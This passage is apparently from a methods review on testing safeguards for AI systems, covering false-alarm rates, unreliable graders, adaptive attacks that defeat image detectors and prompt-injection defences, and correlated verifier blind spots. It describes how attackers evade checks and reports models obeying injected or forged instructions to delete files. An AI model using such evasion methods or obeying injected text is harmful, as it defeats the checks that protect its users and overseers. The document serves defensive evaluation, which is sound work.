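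The guard flagged 27.7% of attacked episodes. In every 100 attacked episodes, it flagged about 8 successes and therefore about 20 failures, leaving about 30 of the roughly 50 failures unflagged. Flagging the same share at random would have left about 36 unflagged, so the guard could pick out some failures, at least when the attacker did not account for it. But it also lowered the success rate on clean episodes by about 8 percentage points. The researchers applied it to recorded runs, so a flag might have come too late to prevent harm.

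Testers can compare two checks only when both have the same false-alarm rate. Trinh and colleagues first found that the combined guard scored 24.6 points higher than a version that read only the plan. But the plan-only version's threshold was badly chosen, and it abstained on 40–67% of clean episodes. When the researchers set both thresholds to target an 8% false-alarm rate, the plan-only version did better, with 48.8% success against 42.2% for the combined guard.

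An abstention may result from a system failure rather than a judgement about the answer. When Gupta and colleagues ran their verifier on problems from a mathematics competition, it certified 19 of 90 attempts and recorded two declines. The other 69 were execution errors, mostly stalls. In a separate diagnostic run on science questions, 52 of the 88 problems that ran to completion never reached a judge because the system had failed to turn the answer into valid steps. If an attack causes such failures, a tester who counts them as rejections will credit the check with catching attacks it never examined.

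### False alarms when attacks are rare

Tests usually contain many attacks, but ordinary traffic may contain few. Suppose a check detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless inputs. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 inputs contain 100 attacks, of which the check flags 90. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless inputs. The precision of its alarms, meaning the share that are correct, is 90/5,085, or 1.8%. In general:

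precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of inputs that are attacks. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, the same check has a precision of 95%. AUROC would not reveal the problem, because it doesn't depend on the share of attacks.

If the operator sends flagged cases to a person, that person will review about 56 for every real attack. For half the alarms to be correct, the check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. Mistakes are usually more common than attacks, so it is easier to reach that share with a check that looks for mistakes. At the alarm rates of SelfChecker, the layer monitor from the first section, about 77% of alarms are correct if the classifier gets 10% of its inputs wrong.

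False-alarm rates for self-verification vary widely between models. Leong asked ten models to examine a harmless maintenance note in their memory and used two other models to judge the responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the note as untrustworthy in all 150 trials and GPT-5.5 in 54, while four models never did. A tester who had used only forged notes would have mistaken Claude's suspicion for perfect detection.

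### What 12 pairs of robot runs can show

Besides comparing different models, Trinh and colleagues ran an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. They tested DeepThinkVLA with its written reasoning and with an empty plan, on clean camera images and on images with random noise. Each comparison has 12 pairs of success rates, one for each combination of four task sets and three random seeds, and each rate is measured over 50 episodes.

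| DeepThinkVLA | Clean | Noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 93.0% | 92.7% | 0.3 points |
| Reasoning off | 92.7% | 91.2% | 1.5 points |

Under noise, the model did 1.5 points better with reasoning than without it, but the difference is not statistically significant. If reasoning made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 35% of the time according to a paired t-test and 59% according to a Wilcoxon test.

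A non-significant result from 12 pairs doesn't rule out a small benefit. The researchers calculate that their design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.85 standard deviations, about 4.6 percentage points here, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The observed difference was 0.28 standard deviations, and they estimate that detecting a difference of that size would take more than 120 pairs.

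The sample is large enough to make a big effect unlikely. An equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude effects beyond a chosen size, put the effect of reasoning within 5 points of zero. The researchers also compared 700 matched pairs of episodes. The robot succeeded only with reasoning in 31 pairs and only without it in 21, a difference of 1.4 points with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 3.5. That interval may be too narrow if episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

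The more serious limit is that noise hardly hurt this model. It lost only 1.5 points even without reasoning, so reasoning had almost no damage to prevent. The ten-step attack, which cut success to 49.8%, would have been a much better test, but the researchers ran the ablation only on clean and noisy images. Nothing in the model's training resembled the empty plan either, although using it barely changed the success rate on clean images. The ablation is therefore evidence against a large benefit under random noise, but it doesn't show what reasoning does under attack.

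### What zero successes can show

Papers sometimes report that no attack got past a check. If 30 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be near 10%, since the chance of 30 failures in a row at that rate is 0.9³⁰, or 4%. The conventional 95% upper limit is 9.5%. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n failures and no successes is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attacks without a success.

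This calculation assumes independent attacks, but repeats of the same few attacks are not independent. In two of Leong's scenarios with forged text removed, models made no unwanted tool calls in 10,245 responses. Treating every response as independent would give an upper limit of 0.03%. But the responses came from only 74 combinations of model and scenario, so Leong calculates a limit of 4.0% from those and warns that even these are not fully independent. Neither limit applies to attacks more effective than those in the sample.

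### Unreliable graders

A person or a program has to decide whether each attack succeeded. This is easiest on tasks with one right answer, and harder when a program or another language model has to interpret free text. A later section covers tasks without a single right answer.

In the first version of his paper, from August 2026, Leong reported that GPT-4.1-mini appeared to detect a forged claim of authority in 148 of 150 trials but went ahead with the deletion in 149. Detection was measured by searching the responses for ten phrases. In October, Leong repeated the experiment and had two other language models read the full responses. The phrase search found a match in all 150 trials, but the two judges never agreed that a response had treated the claim as forged, and only one of them ever thought so. Nearly all the responses had repeated words from the instruction to deny them, for example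 by stating that there was no sign of fabrication. In the revised paper, Leong tells readers not to cite the original result.

The definition of a successful attack can change the result as much as the choice of grader. Over 14,294 trials on 29 hosted models, Leong found an average attack success rate of 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which deletions counted. The 1.21% figure uses the rule Leong fixed in advance, which counted only deletions that named the protected folder. Under that rule, an attack counted as failed if the model deleted the protected folder by deleting its parent folder. The 12.9% figure includes those cases and matches the harm better, but Leong chose that rule after seeing the data. The 20.2% figure counts every deletion.

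Technical failures can also look like safety. In one of Leong's experiments, all 500 trials of GPT-5.5 ended in software errors, which the log recorded as non-deletions. In another, Gemini 3 Flash Preview carried out none of the 50 deletions that the user had authorised, so its 0% attack success rate in the same set-up was not evidence of resistance. Testers can catch these problems by counting errors separately and including legitimate requests for the action the attacker wants.

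A grader that errs equally on both systems may still rank them correctly, but a check often changes the style of the answers, which can change the grader's error rate. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time on both systems. If the grader detects 90% of successes in the base model's short answers and 60% in the checked system's longer ones, the measured rates are 27% and 18%. False positives become a problem when the attacker has many tries. A grader that wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in 50 tries.

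Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Leong's two judges agreed closely, while pairs of open-weight models that audited Gupta and colleagues' certified proofs agreed barely more than expected by chance. Neither Leong nor Gupta and colleagues compared their graders with human judgements. A tester should have people grade a random sample of responses from both systems, without telling them which system produced each one.

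### Hosted models that change during a test

A company can change a hosted model without changing its name, so a comparison made over several weeks may involve two different base models. Leong's work shows how this could produce a false result. In 100 trials per condition, adding a verification protocol to the prompt cut GPT-4.1-mini's deletion rate from 100% to 1% and brought the rates of GPT-5.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0%.

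These effects are large, but they are specific to particular models and wordings. In another experiment, GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in all 150 trials when it was not asked to examine its memory first. With one version of that request, it deleted files in only 6 trials, but with a longer version it still did so in all 150.

In some later tests, GPT-4.1-mini's deletion rate was 0% even without a defence. A tester who had measured the model without the check before this drop, and with the check after it, would have credited the check with the entire drop. Leong can't say how much of the drop came from a change in the model, because the later tests used different scripts. In October, the model again deleted files in every trial of one experiment.

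Hosted models sometimes return a *fingerprint*, a code that identifies the server configuration that produced an answer. Under the same system prompt and attack conditions, GPT-4.1 carried out the deletion in 16 of 74 trials with one fingerprint and in 1 of 126 with another. A check that did nothing would have appeared to cut attack success from 22% to 1% if the base model had happened to run on the first configuration and the checked system on the second.

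Testers can guard against this by running both systems in the same session, in random order, and recording the fingerprint with every trial. Anyone who repeats the test months later has to measure the base model again as well. Testers using an open-weight model can avoid the problem by keeping the exact weights.

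## Testing against an attacker who knows about the check

A comparison can satisfy every control in the previous section and still mislead if the attacker ignored the check. A static attack only has to fool the base model, so its inputs may differ from ordinary ones in ways the check easily detects. An attacker who knows about the check can look for inputs without those differences.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested two detectors of altered digit images. One added an "altered" label to the classifier, and the other was a separate network. When the attack targeted only the undefended classifier, the detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of the altered images. When the attack targeted the whole system, it succeeded on every image, with changes only 10–13% larger than those needed without a detector.

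Keeping the first system's weights secret gave it little protection. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attack by someone who knew how the system worked but not its weights. They trained their own copy on half of the training data and attacked it. The resulting images fooled the defender's copy, which was trained on the other half, 98% of the time.

A static test can also give misleading results because the attack is too simple. A third detector, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images made with two basic attacks. Against a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images.

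### A wrong label and no alarm

To defeat a classifier protected by a detector, an attacker needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag. Gradient-based attacks raise or lower a single number, so the tester has to combine the two aims into one score.

Carlini and Wagner did this by treating the alarm as one more label. Suppose the classifier gives its N labels the scores Z₁ to Z_N, and the detector's score D is positive when it raises an alarm. The combined system keeps the N label scores and adds one for the alarm:

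Z_alarm = (D + 1) · max(Z₁, …, Z_N)

If the highest label score is 5 and D is 0.2, the alarm scores 6 and wins. If D is −0.4, the alarm scores 3 and the label wins. (This assumes the highest label score is positive.) An ordinary attack that targets a wrong label in the combined system therefore searches for images that fool the classifier without setting off the detector.

A check can look more robust than it is if the test attack maximises a poorly chosen score. Suppose the score is the margin by which the wrong label leads, minus the detector's output, and any output above 0 sets off the alarm. Image P has a margin of 10 and a detector output of 4, so it scores 6 but sets off the alarm. Image Q has a margin of 1 and a detector output of −1, so it is a successful attack but scores only 2, and the search ranks it below P. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial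 Example Defenses*, call such a score inconsistent, because even a perfect search for its maximum may not produce a successful attack. One remedy is to give no further credit for fooling the classifier or evading the detector once the image has done so. P then scores −4 and Q scores 0, the maximum.

Other scores match the attacker's goal but are hard to optimise. One detector ran the classifier 30 times on each image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and flagged the image if the outputs varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the extra-label method, but the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the failure to the detector's score, which varied over such a wide range that the attack could not balance it against the size of the change to the image.

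They then searched for images that many randomly thinned copies of the network all mislabelled in the same way. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did make attacks harder. On colour photographs, the changes had to be about five times as large, though people still could not see them. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt could truthfully have reported 60% detection in an adaptive test.

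### Signs that an attack has stalled

An attack may also fail because the gradients carry no useful information. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three causes in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A step such as rounding has no useful gradient, randomness makes the gradient point in a different direction each time, and a long chain of computations can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it explode. In each case, successful attacks may still exist within the permitted range, but following the gradient doesn't lead to them. Added checks often contain steps that cause these problems, such as a yes-or-no rule or a loop that repeats until an answer passes.

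Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One gradient step succeeds more often than many | An attack with many steps should be stronger, so it has probably become stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
| Random search succeeds where the gradient attack fails | The gradients are not guiding the search |
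| Allowing larger changes does not raise success | The attacker can still use every smaller change, and has many more to choose from |
| Success stays below 100% with no limit on the change | The attacker could replace the whole input |

The last sign also applies to a classifier with a detector. If attackers can change an image without limit, they can replace it with an ordinary photograph of whatever they want the classifier to report, and a usable detector has to accept nearly all ordinary photographs.

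These signs sometimes appear in a paper's own results. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros before the classifier reads it. Its developers combined it with training on attacked images and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. Attack images made on a different model, without access to the defended one, lowered accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence using a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Training on attacked images alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

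In the robot experiments in the previous section, going from one gradient step to ten hurt OpenVLA-OFT badly but DeepThinkVLA only slightly. This pattern is milder but deserves the same suspicion. DeepThinkVLA may really be harder to attack, or gradients may be less useful against a model that first writes a plan in words. Testing attacks with more steps, and attacks that search without gradients, would help to tell these explanations apart.

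A tester should keep adding steps until the attack's success rate stops rising. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed. Comparing two systems still requires using the same number of steps against each, but if that number is small, both can look safe. Two systems are equally robust if an attack succeeds equally often against both, even if it takes ten seconds against one and one second against the other.

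### Three rounds of broken defences

Between 2017 and 2020, three studies retested published defences for image classifiers using attacks designed for those defences. Each study found that most or all of the defences it tested failed.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Detectors that used another neural network or extra layers to recognise altered images were the least effective. The next section considers whether such detectors share the mistakes of the networks they check.

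One of the ten detectors succeeded in a static test for an irrelevant reason. It used a statistical summary of the pixels to separate altered digits from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner found that it was detecting faint marks that the usual attacks left on the border of the picture, which is almost always blank in that dataset. An attacker could evade it by leaving the border alone. On colour photographs, which have no blank border, the difference between altered and natural images disappeared.

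Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, whose developers all claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on uninformative gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the seven randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random resizings and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The two defences whose claims survived both trained the classifier on attacked images, and the better of them kept 47% accuracy under attack.

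According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. But when they retested 13 recent defences from leading conferences, their attacks reduced every defence's accuracy to substantially below the claimed level, and in most cases to that of an undefended classifier.

The original testers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences. The word "adaptive" in a paper is therefore weak evidence unless the paper also explains how the attack targets the check being tested.

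One attack that matters for any monitor on internal layers alters an input until its activations at some inner layer match those of a natural image from another class. A monitor like SelfChecker, which compares activations with those of natural images, then has little left to detect.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes half as large, although the classifier is far too slow to use. This limits how much easier detecting attacked images can be than labelling them correctly. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier.

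In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Requiring a correct label on x rules out a detector that rejects everything.

From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that always gives a label. For an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, it works as follows:

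1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If no such image exists, return a random label.

Suppose the attacker started from x and moved it by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x and the detector rejects every mislabeled input within that distance.

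If the detector rejects x̂, step 2 must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, x′, but x′ is also close to x. By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Here d is the distance between two images. Since x′ is within ε of x and the detector accepted it, its label is correct. The classifier doesn't have to identify the original image, because every accepted image in the search area has the same, correct label.

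This holds for every image on which the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε. For example, a detector that is robust on 90% of images when each pixel may change by up to 8/255 can be turned into a classifier that is at least 90% accurate when each pixel may change by up to 4/255.

Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but can correct only one.

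The classifier is impractical because there are too many candidates to search. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values. If each value can move up or down by up to four steps, there are 9³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label, so it may also reject natural images on which the classifier isn't robust.

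Results for *certified* defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, closely fit the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier achieved 39% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector achieved 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier achieved 33% and the detector 32%.

The reduction requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for stickers or patches on an image is the number of adjacent pixels covered, which does not obey it. The reduction also doesn't usefully apply to a web page where an attacker may write any amount of text, because the attack's size has no bound to halve.

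### Using the reduction as a sanity check

A tester can use the reduction to judge a detector before attacking it. The first step is to find the claimed robust accuracy, counting both correct labels and rejections of altered images as successes. If a paper reports only separate error rates, the claim is at least

100% − ordinary error rate − false-alarm rate − missed-attack rate

The tester then halves the permitted change and compares the result with the best robust classifier at that distance. AUROC alone isn't enough for this calculation, because it doesn't give the error rates at any particular threshold.

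Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claims implied a classifier more robust than the best then known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. That implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The smallest gap was between an implied 7% and a best known 5%. The three earlier studies had already defeated detectors from at least six of the 12 papers.

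A paper could include an adaptive test and still make an implausible claim. One detector had a 5% ordinary error rate and a 20% false alarm rate, and it missed 19% of attacks when its developers ran an adaptive attack at a distance of 4. Those rates imply robust accuracy of at least 56%, while the best known classifier had only 10% at the smaller distance of 2. On handwritten digits, the same paper claimed robustness to changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace one digit with another.

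A suspicious result doesn't prove that a detector fails. The implied classifier is slow, and slow robust classifiers might be easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because current evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. On CIFAR-10, for example, training on attacked images can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set, and the difficulty is doing so on new images. But he hasn't proved this, and a detector's developers could have made a real breakthrough. They should then say so openly and expect scrutiny.

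Passing the check is even weaker evidence. One of the two detectors that passed had a claimed score of 66% at 8/255, below the 79% that the best classifier then achieved at 4/255. Tramèr and colleagues had broken that detector in 2020, along with 12 other defences.

The comparison figures date from 2022 or earlier, so a tester should replace them with the best current ones. The 2024 ImageNet classifier from the first section keeps 71% accuracy at 4/255. One ImageNet detector in the survey had a claimed accuracy of 68% at 2/255, which implies 68% at 1/255 and would no longer look remarkable. Another had a claimed accuracy of 76% at 10/255, which implies 76% at 5/255 and would still exceed the 2024 result. The tester should compare a classifier and detector trained on similar amounts of data, because the reduction uses no more data than the detector did.

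### Adaptive attacks on checks for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions reported a similar pattern for language models. They bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the rates for most of these defences were originally reported as near zero.

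*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a check against prompt injection and includes an adaptive test of it. Whenever an agent proposes to use a tool, such as sending an email, AttriGuard tests whether outside text caused the proposal, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. It runs the same model again with the same user request and past actions, but rewrites the outside text in a way that keeps its information and greatly weakens any commands in it. If the model proposes an equivalent action, AttriGuard allows the original one. Otherwise, it blocks the action and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

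The second run needs two safeguards against false alarms. Copying the past actions prevents the runs from diverging for harmless reasons. If both runs call the same tool with different details, another language model checks whether the original action still fits the user's request.

He et al. first tested AttriGuard with four static attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. With AttriGuard in place, the attack success rate was zero or close to it for all four models tested. Without a defence, the same attacks succeeded up to 33% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task.

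The researchers ran the adaptive test with a search method adapted from Nasr and colleagues. The attacker knew how AttriGuard worked, saw which actions it blocked, and had 200 tries at each of 61 randomly chosen cases. The researchers tested other defences the same way. PIGuard and MELON try to detect injected instructions, PromptArmor uses a language model to remove them, and MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist them. The table gives attack success rates on the 61 cases.

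| Defence | Gemini 2.5, static | Gemini 2.5, adaptive | Llama 3.3, static | Llama 3.3, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.92% | 52.46% | 0% | 55.74% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.51% | 0% | 40.98% |
| MELON | 0% | 81.97% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaSecAlign | not tested | not tested | 1.64% | 24.59% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.56% | 0% | 9.84% |

On Gemini, PromptArmor, MELON and AttriGuard performed similarly against the static attacks but very differently against the adaptive attack. The adaptive search defeated some defences, so AttriGuard's low attack success rates are more informative than they would be alone. However, the sample is small. The rates correspond to four and six successes out of 61, with 95% intervals of about 2% to 16% and 4% to 20%.

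He and colleagues also raised the budget to 500 tries per case, on Gemini only. Success against MELON rose to 90.16%, but against AttriGuard it stayed at 6.56%. A plateau can mean that few weaknesses remain or that the search has stopped producing new kinds of attack. The successful attacks on AttriGuard took a median of 6.5 tries, and the extra 300 tries added no successes. Another kind of search, or a skilled person, might still find more.

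All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. In many tasks, looking up more information is a reasonable step, so the agent proposed it even after AttriGuard had weakened the outside text. The attack success rate therefore depends on how many of the attacker's aims resemble something the user might want, and an attacker who can choose such aims could succeed more than 6.56% of the time. The evaluation excluded cases in which the user had told the agent to follow the outside text, as well as attacks that changed only what the agent wrote.

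The main caveat is that AttriGuard's developers, He and colleagues, ran the test themselves. This is a reason for caution because nearly all of the 13 image defences that failed in 2020 had passed their own developers' adaptive tests. AttriGuard's developers also used a stricter setting for the adaptive test than for their main static results. In a separate experiment on GPT-4.1-mini, this setting lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.59% to 67.65%, so the best robustness and usefulness figures come from different versions of the check.

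Adaptive attackers can also differ in what they know. Thota, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Intent and Harm*, tested a check in which one language model examines the user's request, another examines the answer, and a third resolves disagreements. Two kinds of adaptive attack succeeded 7.3% and 8.9% of the time, compared with 21.9% and 24.1% when a single model did the checking with step-by-step reasoning. But this attacker knew only the structure of the check and couldn't see its intermediate decisions, whereas the attacker on AttriGuard could. The success rates are similar to those against AttriGuard, but they don't show that the two checks are equally robust.

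### What a credible adaptive test must report

- **The threat model**, including what the attacker knows about the check and whether they see its decisions.
- **The combined goal**, with an explanation of why a high score for the attack means a wrong outcome and no alarm.
- **Static and adaptive success rates** on the same inputs, with the check at the same setting and the number of inputs stated.
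- **Success at several budgets**, continued until it levels off, and the results of at least one attack that doesn't use gradients.
- **The combined result of all attacks**, counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds. If two attacks each break a different 30 of 100 inputs, the attack success rate is 60%, not 30%.
- **The cost to ordinary use**, including the false-alarm rate. For detectors, Carlini and Wagner recommend giving the detection rate at 1% false alarms.
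- **The attacks that failed**, and what the testers changed in response.
- **Who ran the test**, whether the code is public, and whether anyone changed the check afterwards. A changed check needs a new adaptive attack.

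## Testing whether the check shares the model's mistakes

A check can fail because an attacker searched for inputs that mislead both it and the model, or because it tends to make the same mistakes as the model. Adaptive attacks don't separate these two causes. Carlini and Wagner, for example, searched for images that would fool both a classifier and its detector, so their success doesn't show that the two networks share mistakes on ordinary inputs. A tester has to run the check on errors the model made when it wasn't under attack to find out whether they do.

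The result matters most to anyone who plans to use several checks, or run one check several times, because the benefit of each extra check depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the others'.

### If checks made independent mistakes

Suppose a system returns an answer only if k checks all pass it. Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right before any checking, and let α be the false-accept rate, the probability that a check passes a wrong answer. Assume for now that the checks never reject a right answer. Each check then keeps all the right answers and a fraction α of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds of being right by 1/α:

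odds after k checks = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × (1/α)ᵏ

If half the answers are right before any checks and α is 0.3, each check multiplies the odds that a returned answer is right by about 3.3. After five checks, the odds are about 410 to 1, so 99.8% of the returned answers are right. After ten, the odds are about 170,000 to 1, or 99.9994%.

This calculation assumes that wrong answers that pass the first check are no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the second. That is hard to believe when the checks are runs of one language model or of several similarly trained models.

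### Why the surviving errors are the hard ones

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, drops the assumption by giving each wrong answer its own false-accept rate. A careless slip might have a rate of 0.05 and a plausible misconception a rate of 0.95. A wrong answer with rate α passes k checks with probability αᵏ. The share of all wrong answers that pass k checks is therefore the average of αᵏ over those answers, which statisticians call the k-th moment of α and Han writes as m_k. Since the right answers all pass, the share of returned answers that are right is

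r_k = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) · m_k)

If every wrong answer has the same rate, m_k is αᵏ and the formula gives the result for independent checks. If the rates vary, m_k exceeds αᵏ from the second check onwards.

Suppose the same check is run repeatedly on 100 wrong answers, and its false-accept rate is 0.15 for 80 of them and 0.9 for the other 20. The first run passes 12 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, or 30% overall. If the checks' errors were independent, the second run would pass 30% of the remaining 30, leaving 9. Instead it passes about 18, or 60%, and the third run passes 83% of those. The pass rate rises, even though the check is unchanged, because the earlier runs removed most of the errors it catches easily.

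Han measures how much the rates vary with a correlation:

ρ = Var(α) / (ᾱ · (1 − ᾱ))

Here ᾱ is the average false-accept rate and Var(α) is the variance of the rates. The result equals the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. It is 0 if all wrong answers have the same rate, and 1 if each either always passes or never passes.

The paper's main example has p₀ = 0.5, an average false-accept rate of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3. It assumes the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. The table's last column follows from the same assumptions.

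| Checks passed | Right, if independent | Right, with correlation 0.3 | Remaining wrong answers that the next check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 51% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 78% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 87% |

The true failure rate is about 20 times what the independence formula predicts after five checks, and about 3,000 times after ten. Going from five checks to ten would cut failures about 400-fold if the checks were independent, but with this correlation it cuts them less than threefold. The two columns agree after one check, so a tester who measures only one check and extrapolates will miss the problem.

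### How a blind spot caps reliability

Some errors may pass every time. If a share w of the wrong answers falls into such a blind spot, m_k can never drop below w, and reliability can never exceed

p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) · w)

With p₀ = 0.5 and a blind spot that covers 10% of the wrong answers, the ceiling is 91%. However many of these checks the operator adds, together they can multiply the odds of being right by at most 1/w, which is 10 here. Only a check with a different blind spot can raise the ceiling.

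### When another check does harm

Real checks also reject some right answers. Let β be the probability that a check passes a particular right answer, and let E stand for an average over answers. The formula becomes

r_k = p₀ · E[βᵏ] / (p₀ · E[βᵏ] + (1 − p₀) · E[αᵏ])

An extra check helps only if it passes a larger share of the remaining right answers than of the remaining wrong ones. In Han's example, each check passes 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, so the first check is useful. Reliability rises from 50% to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after twenty, although the formula for independent checks gives a figure near 100%.

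Additional checks stop helping once most of the remaining errors are ones that nearly always pass. The fifth check passes about 75% of the remaining right answers and 74% of the remaining wrong ones, so it still helps slightly. The sixth passes 76% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones, so it slightly lowers the share of answers that are right. By then the checks have also rejected 82% of all the right answers.

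When a system retries until an answer passes a check, false rejections seem to make it less reliable as well as slower, though Han suggests that they only slow it down. If a check passes half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the answer that finally passes is no more likely to be right than the model's first attempt. If the check passed all of the right answers and still half of the wrong ones, the final answer would be more likely to be right than the first attempt.

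Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge each other's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The models recognised right answers less often on hard problems. They tended to check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the answers, so a mistake in their own solution could make them reject a right answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake.

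Han's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who tested the model only on 4,000 simulated cases. The model recovered the correlations built into the simulation. This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but real checks may not meet them. One strong assumption is that a single number per answer captures everything the checks have in common.

### Why the average rate misleads under attack

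Han does not apply the model to attackers, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference. The average false-accept rate describes the errors a network makes when no one is attacking it. An attacker searches for inputs that produce a wrong answer the check will almost always accept.

In the main example, only about 1.5% of wrong answers have a false-accept rate above 0.9. A wrong answer picked at random passes ten checks 1.8% of the time, but one from this group passes them at least 35% of the time. An attacker with enough tries, or with feedback on which ones came close, can find this group. A low average false-accept rate therefore offers little reassurance under attack, and the highest rate that an adaptive attack can reach is more useful. The website visits that got past AttriGuard may reflect a blind spot of this kind.

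### Do models accept their own errors?

The best evidence on this question comes from a study of medical images, *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It tested six fairly small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on five sets of medical questions. Each model answered and then, in a fresh session, judged whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

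A high rate could just mean that the models approve of nearly everything. The researchers therefore had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had produced them. They then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were to all the judges. All six models still accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepts half of the comparable errors made by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 implies that it accepts about 70% of its own, and 8.53 implies about 90%.

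Hiding the proposed answer doesn't solve the problem. When the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they made the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. This is evidence against the idea that a model accepts its errors only because it has seen the proposed answer. The model often seems to misread the image in the same way both times.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in text. The study tested 37 language models on nine sets of problems and measured each check by its *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked another model from the same family, and generally largest when it checked a model from a different family. More accurate models were not better at improving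 their own answers.

The researchers also found that a checking model accepted more wrong answers the more closely its own solutions matched the wording of those it was judging. They count the raw version of a model and its further-trained version as two families, although both come from the same initial training, which limits the result somewhat.

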